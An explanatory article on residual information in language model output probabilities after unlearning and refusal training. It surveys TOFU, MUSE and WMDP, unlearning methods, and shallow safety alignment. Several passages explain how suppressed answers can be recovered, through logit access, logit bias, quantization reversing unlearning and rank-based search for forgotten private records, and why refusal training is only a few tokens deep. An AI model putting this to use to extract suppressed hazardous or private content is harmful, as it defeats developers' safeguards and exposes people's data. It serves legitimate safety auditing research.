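# Information left in a language model's output probabilities after safety training and unlearning

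## Output probabilities, safety interventions and levels of access

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, and a separate procedure uses these scores to pick one. Readers see only the token picked, but the other scores contain information about what the model could have written instead.

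Developers don't want language models to output certain text, such as private data, copyrighted passages and instructions for building weapons. Most of the safety interventions meant to prevent this lower the scores the model gives such text. The text still has a score, however, and the model may still have the knowledge behind it. A person's ability to recover the text depends on how the intervention changed the scores and how many of them that person can see.

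### From scores to text

The raw score of a token is its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. Because an exponential is never zero, every token gets a nonzero probability, however low its logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged.

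The log-probability (logprob) of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certainty, about −2.3 for one chance in ten and about −6.9 for one in a thousand. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the logprob of the answer is the sum of the tokens' logprobs. A token's rank is its position in the vocabulary sorted by logit, with rank 1 for the highest logit.

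A token's probability drops quickly with its rank. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that among the top-ranked tokens, the logit falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the rank, so the probability falls as a power of the rank (an approximate Zipf law). The many low-ranked tokens that ordinary decoding rarely or never selects form the tail, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) called unreliable. Each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the tail is improbable, but their combined probability is high enough to make text incoherent when a program samples from the full distribution.

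Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding methods by the quality of the prose they produce, but the choice of method also determines whether a suppressed token can ever appear in the output. Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a temperature setting, T, that divides every logit before the softmax. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a T above 1 flattens it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set widens when probability is spread over many tokens and narrows when it is concentrated on a few.

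*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes all of these decoding methods as a single pipeline that divides the logits by the temperature, truncates the distribution, rescales it and draws a token. Greedy decoding is top-k decoding with k = 1. Greedy, top-k and top-p decoding cut off the tail, so tokens outside the kept set can't be drawn, while temperature only reshapes the tail.

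### A five-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with logits 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after some question. Token A is the answer a developer wants to remove. An intervention subtracts 8 from A's logit and leaves the others unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Log-probability after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
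| A | 5 | 0.826 | −3 | 0.0016 | −6.4 | 1, then 5 |
| B | 3 | 0.112 | 3 | 0.643 | −0.4 | 2, then 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.041 | 2 | 0.237 | −1.4 | 3, then 2 |
| D | 1 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.087 | −2.4 | 4, then 3 |
| E | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.032 | −3.4 | 5, then 4 |

Token A has gone from the most likely token to the least likely. The probabilities of the other four have all risen by the same factor, so B is still about 2.7 times as likely as C.

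Greedy decoding now always produces B. Top-k sampling with k = 3 never produces A, and neither does top-p sampling at 0.95, since B, C and D together already have a probability of 0.966. With plain sampling at temperature 1, a batch of a thousand draws would contain A once or twice on average, and roughly four out of five such batches would contain it at least once. Raising the temperature to 2 increases A's probability to 0.022, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to about five in a million.

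Subtracting 3 instead of 8 would have been enough to hide A from a test that uses greedy decoding, since B would already rank first, but A would keep a probability of 0.19. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) warn in *TOFU* of an "illusion of forgetting" of this kind, in which a model starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding but assigns the right answer the same probability as before. They therefore measure probabilities as well as the generated text.

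### The interventions and the test sets

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the primary safeguard against malicious use, but says that adversarial prompts can bypass it.

Fine-tuning-based unlearning trains a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen a chosen body of data, the forget set. The simplest version lowers the probability of those texts. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat whether the weights still encode the information as an open question.

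Model editing makes a local change to a particular fact and is meant to leave the model's other abilities unchanged. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from unlearning by its goal, because editing replaces the old answer with a new one, while unlearning doesn't have to supply a replacement.

Decoding-time suppression changes a model's output scores but not its weights, for instance by subtracting the logits of a second model that retains the forget set well. Anyone who has the weights can skip that step and recover the original answers, so Hu and colleagues regard the information as "only masked".

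Three public test sets recur in this research. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model these pairs, then try to make it forget some of them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books to score unlearning on six criteria, including verbatim recall, factual knowledge and signs that a text was in the training data. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions. The released version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

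### Suppression and removal

Suppression makes a model unlikely to output an answer, whereas removal leaves nothing in the model from which anyone could recover it. Token A was only suppressed, because its logit of −3 is still there and adding 8 to it restores the original distribution exactly.

Papers distinguish removal from suppression in slightly different ways. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses removal for the influence of particular training examples on a model's parameters and suppression for information in its outputs. It argues that treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a grade between them, in which the knowledge is weaker in the internal representations but still present. Only its top grade, equivalence to a model trained from scratch without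 the forget set, would hold against an adversary who has the weights, and the survey considers that grade an open challenge for large models.

Developers settle for suppression largely because it is feasible. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning methods, notes that true removal often means modifying every parameter, which is hard to scale and may damage the model, and that even then complete erasure is hard to guarantee.

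*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) formally describes a difficulty with suppression methods, which pick a set of answers to penalise and hold their total probability below a ceiling. If the set is too narrow, unwanted answers outside it leak, and if it is too broad, the method also takes probability away from answers that the remaining training data support. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", notes that a model that never saw the forget set may still give similar outputs a nonzero probability, because the same information can appear elsewhere in its training data. Driving an answer's probability towards zero can therefore push it below what such a model would assign.

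### Why the standard is a retrained model

A score of zero on questions about the forget set is the wrong goal for unlearning, because a model that doesn't know the answers will still guess some correctly. On WMDP's four-choice questions, random guessing scores about 25%. Hu and colleagues use a set of invented personal records that includes blood types. There are eight types, so a random guess has a one-in-eight chance of being correct.

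Free-text answers can also score above zero when the model hasn't been trained on the facts. Before Llama-2-7B was trained on TOFU's invented authors, its answers about them scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. After training, they scored 0.98. Correct answers in TOFU tend to repeat the author's name and the wording of the question, so a model can match some of the words without having learned anything about the author.

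Researchers therefore compare an unlearned model with a retrained model, one trained without the forget set. On the MUSE news articles, the model trained on everything scored 63.9 for knowledge of the forget set, and the retrained model scored 33.1. On the Harry Potter books, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. Lee and colleagues ran two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), without safeguards for the rest of the model's knowledge. Both methods reduced the score to 0.0 on both collections, but only by breaking the models, which also scored 0.0 on the material they were supposed to keep.

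Unlearning that goes too far can also reveal what was removed. Lee and colleagues use the term over-unlearning for cases where the model gives the forget set an abnormally low probability, below that of comparable text it was never trained on. An observer can infer from that gap that the text was once in the training data. In the five-token example, a model that doesn't know the answer might give each token a probability of 0.2. Token A's probability of 0.0016 is about 125 times lower, so an observer could pick out A by how unlikely it is.

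Maini and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. For each forget-set question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusted for answer length. They compute these ratios for the unlearned model and for a model trained only on the retained data, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. They argue against comparing raw probabilities because two models trained on the same retained data with different random seeds can assign different probabilities. None of their four baseline methods passed the test on the smallest forget set, which was 1% of the data.

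A model retrained without the data to be forgotten also serves as a control for recovery methods. If a method extracts as many "forgotten" answers from this model as from the unlearned one, those answers are guesses. Hu and colleagues ran their recovery method on such a control, and the method's scores fluctuated around chance.

Qiu and colleagues note that this standard is hard to apply to full-scale models, because retraining is generally infeasible and outside auditors cannot get the data. Test sets avoid the problem by adding the forget set late. Lee and colleagues, for example, took base models that had not been trained on the relevant texts and fine-tuned each one twice, with and without the forget set. This is harder for knowledge scattered through the original training data, as much of WMDP's subject matter presumably is. The baseline then has to be the 25% accuracy of random guessing,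 which is a rough substitute because a model with sound general knowledge of biology could rule out some wrong options even if it had no hazardous knowledge.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no method that uses only the forget set, the data to be unlearned, can match the retrained model from every starting point. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets. The damage to accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% with the order, and unlearning was slowest in models trained on the forget set last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the gap between models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Their argument does not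 cover methods that also use the data to be kept. It limits which methods can reach the retraining standard and gives a reason not to treat one retrained model's exact probabilities as the only correct ones, but it does not make zero probability a better target.

### Levels of access

Access to a model's output distribution ranges from seeing a single word to having the entire model. The table lists six levels of access, from least to most, and what someone could learn from each about token A after it has been suppressed.

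| Level of access | What the user gets | What it discloses about token A |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens the decoder picks | An appearance in one or two of a thousand draws, if nothing cuts off the tail |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | The text and a number for each token in it | The value −6.4, in the rare draw that picks A |
| Top-k access | Log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens | With k = 3, only that A and E share 0.034 |
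| Top-k access with logit bias | The same, after the user adds chosen numbers to chosen logits | Its score, once a bias lifts it into the visible list |
| Full-logit access | Scores for the whole vocabulary | The value −3, the lowest of the five |
| Weights | The model itself | All of the above, and the inner layers |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a coarser scale with three levels: black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access, which includes log-probabilities, and white-box access, which includes full logits and activations. Liu and colleagues instead measure access by m, the number of top tokens whose probabilities the provider returns, which ranges from zero (text alone) to the size of the vocabulary.

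Commercial interfaces that have returned probabilities fall in the middle of the access scale. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a well-known service that returned either samples or the five highest log-probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) formally describes top-k access with logit bias and reports no known production model that returned the complete logits.

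Top-k access still reveals some information about the tokens it hides. No hidden token can be more probable than the last one shown, and when the interface returns true log-probabilities, subtracting the visible probabilities from 1 gives the exact total for the hidden tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this total in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, using a small Qwen3 model they had trained on mathematics problems. With the top 20 of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary visible, the hidden tokens held 0.176 of the probability on average.

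## How unlearning and refusal training move tokens in the ranking

Unlearning and refusal training adjust the model's weights in many small steps, and each step changes every logit in the vocabulary. The intervention in the five-token example, by contrast, subtracted 8 from one logit and left the others alone. The final ranking depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so two methods can both move the right answer out of first place and still leave very different rankings.

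### Gradient ascent

A language model normally learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss. At one position in a text, this loss is minus the logprob of the token y that actually comes next:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

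Ordinary training moves the logits against this gradient. The target's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p_y, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, runs the same calculation on the forget set with the sign reversed. A step of size η gives

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

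The downward push on the target token is weak when the token is likely and approaches its maximum as the token becomes improbable. The other tokens rise according to how likely they already were, so a token near the bottom of the ranking barely rises.

The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the five-token example from two starting points: the original distribution and the one in which A's probability has already fallen to 0.0016.

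| Token | Original probability | After one step | Probability with A already low | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.826 | 0.786 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.643 | 0.741 |
| C | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.237 | 0.181 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| E | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

The step lowers A's logit by 0.17 from the original distribution, and by almost 1 when A is already improbable. In the second case, A's probability falls by only 0.001, but B's rises by 0.098. Nearly all of B's gain comes from C, D and E, which are unrelated to the forgotten answer.

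If we repeat the gradient ascent step from the original distribution, B overtakes A after five steps and A falls to last place after nine. By then B has a probability of 0.99, so the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than it originally gave the right one. B is also more than 100 times as likely as C, whereas subtracting 8 from A's logit kept B 2.7 times as likely as C.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a "squeezing effect", in which training that lowers a target token's probability always raises the probability of the most likely other token, and raises it more when the target is already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences in reinforcement learning, where penalising an unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one.

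These calculations move the logits at a single position directly. In a real model, a step changes weights that every position and question share, so the damage spreads. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on TOFU and observed what they call catastrophic collapse. The model's performance on everything it was supposed to keep quickly dropped to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the gradient keeping a constant size even after the model has forgotten an answer, so that each additional step moves the weights further from where they started.

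When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of TOFU, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then got much worse. Stopping early is possible, but they found no pattern in which step is best.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO is Zhang and colleagues' attempt to make the push fade. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats each forget-set answer as the one to avoid:

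$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here r is π_θ(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x). The first is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer y to question x, and the second is the probability that the model gave it before unlearning. The setting β is a positive number. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, which can fall without limit, this one can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient for each example, multiplied by a weight:

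$$W = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

W starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally.

In the five-token example, A has fallen from 0.826 to 0.0016. With β = 1, the weight is 0.004, and a step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.004 instead of almost 1. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.70, and the same step lowers the logit by about 0.70. But real answers are longer, and the ratio in the formula is a product over all their tokens. For an answer of ten tokens, each as heavily suppressed as A, the weight at β = 0.1 is again 0.004.

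The weight changes the size of the push but not its direction. Each NPO step still sends most of the freed probability to the token that was already ahead, but the steps become negligible before the squeezing goes as far as under gradient ascent. For a simple logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

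The protection also comes late, because the weight W is about 1 for every example early in training, however easy or hard the example is to forget. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) points out that NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent and may do much of its damage before W falls. The paper's alternative, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the answer's logprob by its length. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which also analyses NPO as reweighted gradient ascent, finds that NPO unlearns less strongly than plain gradient ascent but does less harm to the rest of the model.

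On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain term, meaning ordinary training on the data to be kept. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, this was the only method to pass the statistical test against a retrained model while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The resulting model's answers about forgotten authors kept the usual sentence pattern but changed the facts, which is roughly what a model never trained on those authors would produce.

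### Refusal answers and scrambled hidden states

A developer can also leave the forgotten answer alone and train the model to say something else. In "I don't know" (IDK) training, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}|x)$$

where ỹ is a text such as "I don't know". The gradient is the one derived above, with the refusal's first token as the target. That token's logit rises, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to its probability.

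Suppose the example has a sixth token, R, which begins a refusal and starts with a logit of 0. Five steps of size 1 raise R's probability from 0.006 to 0.67, making it the most likely token. A drops from 0.82 to 0.14 but is still second, followed by B, C, D and E in their old order. The most likely content token always loses the most, so the gaps narrow. A was 7.4 times as likely as B and is now 1.4 times as likely. But steps this small can't make two content tokens swap places, and once R's probability is close to 1, further steps barely change the others. Refusal training that fine-tunes on written refusals to harmful requests has the same limit because it uses the same loss.

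In a real model, shared weights can disturb this order somewhat and also make the refusal spread to other questions. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with IDK or DPO also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on a hidden state, the vector that an intermediate layer computes for each token. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its forget loss as

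$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where M_θ(x) is the hidden state for a forget-set text, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. The gradient with respect to the hidden state is 2(M_θ(x) − c u), which points along the line between the current state and the random target and shrinks as the state gets closer. No token's probability appears in it. The logits change only because the later layers receive an input they can't interpret, so the loss doesn't determine whether the right answer ends up second or fifty-thousandth.

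| Method | Direct effect on the forgotten token | Where the freed probability goes | When the push fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Pushes it down, hardest when it is already improbable | Mostly to the likeliest other token | Never |
| NPO | As gradient ascent, times a weight | As gradient ascent | As the answer's probability falls below its original value |
| IDK training | Pushes it down in proportion to its probability | To the refusal | As the refusal becomes near certain |
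| RMU | None | Wherever the later layers send it | As the hidden state nears the random vector |

### Distributions after unlearning

Measurements on real models agree with parts of this picture. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, compared the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning on a data set of invented private details. In Llama-2, several tokens initially had substantial probability, and the suppression happened in two stages. First, the top token dropped and the second most likely token took its place, as B does in the example. The NPO model was at this stage. The gradient-ascent model had reached the second stage, where the other likely tokens were suppressed too and the probability moved to unrelated ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues warn that the promoted token may itself be sensitive, since the second most likely answer to a private question can also be true.

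In Gemma, a single token had almost all the probability before unlearning, which then spread it more evenly over random tokens. The logit calculation instead predicts that B becomes ever more dominant. The difference is probably due to shared weights, since the forget set contains many answers and steps against one also disturb the tokens promoted by steps against others. The evidence comes from plots for individual prompts, so it shows that both patterns occur but not how often.

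Fan and colleagues compared logits after NPO and RMU on WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell to 28% with NPO and 27% with RMU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the two methods changed the logits differently. NPO pushed the logits of all four option letters down to similarly low values, far below those of the meaningless tokens that the model now tended to write. RMU kept the overall pattern of logits closer to the original model's but changed the order of the four letters. On one question, both unlearned models picked the same wrong letter, but in free text the NPO model only repeated a fragment of a username, while the RMU model wrote an English phrase that didn't answer the question.

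A wrong choice can therefore mean that the right option fell a place or two in the ranking, or that the model no longer ranks any of the options highly. To tell these cases apart, Fan and colleagues also measured how often a free-text answer implied the correct one. The score was 0.70 for the original model, 0.02 for NPO and 0.16 for RMU. NPO's lower score is weaker evidence of unlearning than it would otherwise be, because the model produced gibberish, which can't imply a correct answer. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%.

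Among methods that train a model to refuse, the scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.38. The best of these, IDK+AP, combines IDK training with a term that preserves normal answers to other questions. A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that the content tokens have moved in the ranking, since a model that reliably says "I don't know" would score low even if their order hadn't changed. Methods that recover answers from token ranks rely on that order.

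Some of these changes are so small that rounding the model's weights can reverse them. When Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of an NPO-unlearned model to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, its knowledge score on MUSE's Harry Potter books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. A model retrained without the books scores 28.9, so rounding may mostly have undone excessive unlearning. On WMDP, the same rounding left NPO's accuracy at 28%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found that a milder change of number format reduced their measure of forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

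ReLearn trains the model on vague but relevant replies, such as saying that fans can reach an author "through conventional electronic communication channels". It does not directly lower the probability of the forgotten answer. The method is similar to IDK training, but the replacement text varies with the question. On the private details, a model trained with ReLearn forgot a little less than one trained with NPO (0.88 against 0.99) but kept much more of its other knowledge (0.74 against 0.45).

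### Suppression at the first token of a fact

Most words in an answer don't contain the fact that unlearning targets. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title does. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found that such knowledge tokens made up less than 10% of responses on RWKU, a test set about real people. They then checked whether unlearning changes these positions more than the rest.

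Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q. In the five-token example, subtracting 8 from A's logit produces a divergence of 1.74 from the original distribution.

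Xu, Qu and colleagues used 300 questions about Stephen King to compare a model before and after unlearning with RULE, a reinforcement-learning method. The average divergence between the two versions was 0.246 at ordinary positions and 0.770 at knowledge tokens. When a fact spanned several tokens, the change was mainly at the first. The later tokens were largely unaffected, presumably because the first token and ordinary spelling leave little choice about what follows. If so, the model has lost the step where it selects an answer but can still complete one that has been started.

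This finding, published in October 2026, comes from one subject, and a single worked example illustrates the first-token pattern. RULE also starts from a model that has learned to refuse, so the result may not hold for gradient ascent or NPO, which push against every token of an answer. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows nearly the reverse in a model that answers questions about pictures. After gradient ascent on a person's birthplace, the model could no longer form the sentence's opening, producing "This am", but it still favoured the first two pieces of "Copenhagen". Stock phrases recur in many forget-set answers, so the pushes against them add up, whereas each birthplace appears only a few times.

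As a remedy, Cai and colleagues estimate the distribution that a model ignorant of the fact would produce at each token position. They show the original model photographs of unrelated people, ask the same question about each and average the resulting distributions. In these averages, words such as "was born in" keep a probability near 1, while the probability for the birthplace is no longer concentrated on one answer. Unlearning then trains the model towards the averages, which weakens the training signal on ordinary words and leaves it stronger on the fact.

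Xu, Qu and colleagues estimated how a model distributes probability when it doesn't know an answer by comparing 50 facts that their model knew with 50 invented ones that it couldn't have known. The top token's average probability was 0.68 for the known facts and 0.25 for the invented ones, and the five most likely tokens together had 0.89 and 0.51. A model that doesn't know an answer spreads its probability widely, so it wouldn't put 0.99 on one wrong token, as the model does after gradient ascent in the five-token example. Their own method, KARU, penalises knowledge tokens individually and rewards a flatter distribution where they occur. It raised the divergence at knowledge tokens to 1.133 and kept the divergence at ordinary positions at 0.219.

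### Base and aligned models, token by token

Refusal training is usually part of alignment, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests by greedy decoding, then looked up each chosen token's rank in the base model, given the same preceding text. They called a position unshifted if the token also ranked first in the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

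For Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the chat model's chosen tokens were in the base model's top three. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. Many of the shifted tokens set the tone of a reply, such as "Thank" and "However", or began a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences shrank as the answer went on, and after about five tokens the aligned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model.

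Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. However, they compared the models only along text that the aligned model wrote. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", a base model will also continue with a refusal, so agreement there doesn't show how either model would score the content that the refusal replaced.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests from a safety test set with harmful answers from another model. They then computed the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token of the answers. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Further into the answer, the aligned model's distribution was close to that of the base model, which had no refusal training.

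Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Base models can already continue a refusal, so training has to change only the opening of a reply to make a model look safe. Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In another experiment, the researchers made base models start their replies with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

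The cross-entropy gradient explains why refusal training has little effect beyond the first few tokens. At each token of a written refusal, the gradient raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model already assigns to that token. The opening word is improbable for a base model, so its gradient is large. After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is already likely, so the gradient nearly disappears. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument formally and shows that, for a base model, the learning signal effectively ends after the early tokens. Qi and colleagues add that the training data rarely contain a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets partway into a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty for what it would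 generate there. Studies with access to output scores have obtained content that models refused to give.

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This made its output probabilities differ more from the base model's at later tokens in harmful answers, and often made it more robust against common attacks. They also designed a fine-tuning objective that limits how much the probabilities of the first few tokens can change, so that later customisation is less likely to erase the refusals. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

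### Newer measurements

Later studies have found similar patterns in models newer than Llama-2. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence in Llama-3.1-8B of about 1.8 at the first positions of replies to harmful requests and about 0.5 at later positions. They attribute the decline to gradients that weaken with position, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction.

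They also listed the tokens that the base model rated higher than the aligned model did. Harmful requests produced more of these tokens than harmless ones, both at the first positions (45 against 30) and after the fifteenth (35 against 25). Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. A late divergence of 0.5 may therefore reflect differences in style, and is weak evidence of whether the aligned model rates harmful content lower. The token lists are also less reliable because the base model came from the Llama 3.1 release and the aligned model from Llama 3.

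Penalising these tokens during decoding kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the reply. It also cut the success rate of one type of attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change in scores on most ability tests. Even tokens that look harmless on their own evidently help to steer a reply. Bach and colleagues then built the penalty into training, so that the model could be deployed without running the base model alongside it.

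*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' rank comparison to training for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, close to the 2023 figures. Reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm left 95.1% unshifted and shifted only 0.2%. Neither run trained the model to refuse requests, but the contrast shows that the amount of reordering depends on the training method as well as on what the model learns.

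Two late-2026 studies found deeper changes in models that reason about safety before they answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent and then commit to a decision. The divergence between the models with and without this training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards a model for sound safety reasoning and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout replies on safety data and very low on general data.

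Shallow alignment thus results from particular training recipes and is not a fixed property of language models. In *ShallowDefend*, though, the two models still converge after they have output the decision whether to answer, so the safety training mostly affects that decision. The longer-lasting divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* is stronger evidence of a deep change in behaviour. However, divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary, so it can be high even when a suppressed answer still ranks second or third.

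## Recovering forgotten answers from token ranks

Gradient ascent pushes a forgotten answer towards the bottom of the ranking, while refusal training leaves it near the top, just below the refusal. An auditor who knows which method a developer used therefore knows which end of the ranking to search. In August 2026, Hu and colleagues tested how much they could recover this way from models that had supposedly forgotten invented personal records.

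### The records and the models

The data set covers 400 invented people, whose names combine 20 first names with 20 last names. Each person has a random year of birth, blood type, Canadian-style postcode and nine-digit social insurance number (SIN). With four wordings of the question for each attribute, the data set has 6,400 question-answer pairs. The answers follow a fixed template, such as "Emma Harris's year of birth is 1980." Each question has exactly one right answer, which can't be inferred from other people's records because the values are random.

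Hu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on these pairs until the models reproduced the answers word for word. They then made the models forget one attribute at a time, using 20 people for birth years and blood types but only five for postcodes and SINs.

They compared five unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) uses only the forget set. Gradient difference (GD) adds ordinary training on records to be kept, while GA+KL instead adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's distribution on those records. The other two are NPO and preference optimization (PO), which is another name for IDK training. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the best average of forgetting and accuracy on the other records, so the models they audited looked good on the usual measures.

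The score is an average error between 0 and 1, and a higher error means more apparent forgetting. Each attribute has its own error measure, so a random guess scores differently on each:

| Attribute | Possible values | Error | Average error of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 31 | Years off, up to 20, divided by 20 | 0.49 |
| Blood type | 8 | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.875 |
| Postcode | 17,576,000 | Share of the six characters that are wrong | 0.93 |
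| SIN | 1,000,000,000 | Single-digit edits needed to correct it, divided by 9 | Below 0.9 |

### Three ways to search a short list

The auditor gives the model the question and the start of the answer, for instance "Emma Harris's year of birth is", and then considers only the tokens that the format allows next. In a postcode, these are the 26 letters at the first, third and fifth positions and the ten digits at the others. Restricted greedy decoding takes the most likely token on this short list, and restricted inverse greedy decoding takes the least likely:

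$$v_t^{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_{v \in C_t} p(v \mid q, v_{<t}), \qquad v_t^{\text{inverse}} = \arg\min_{v \in C_t} p(v \mid q, v_{<t})$$

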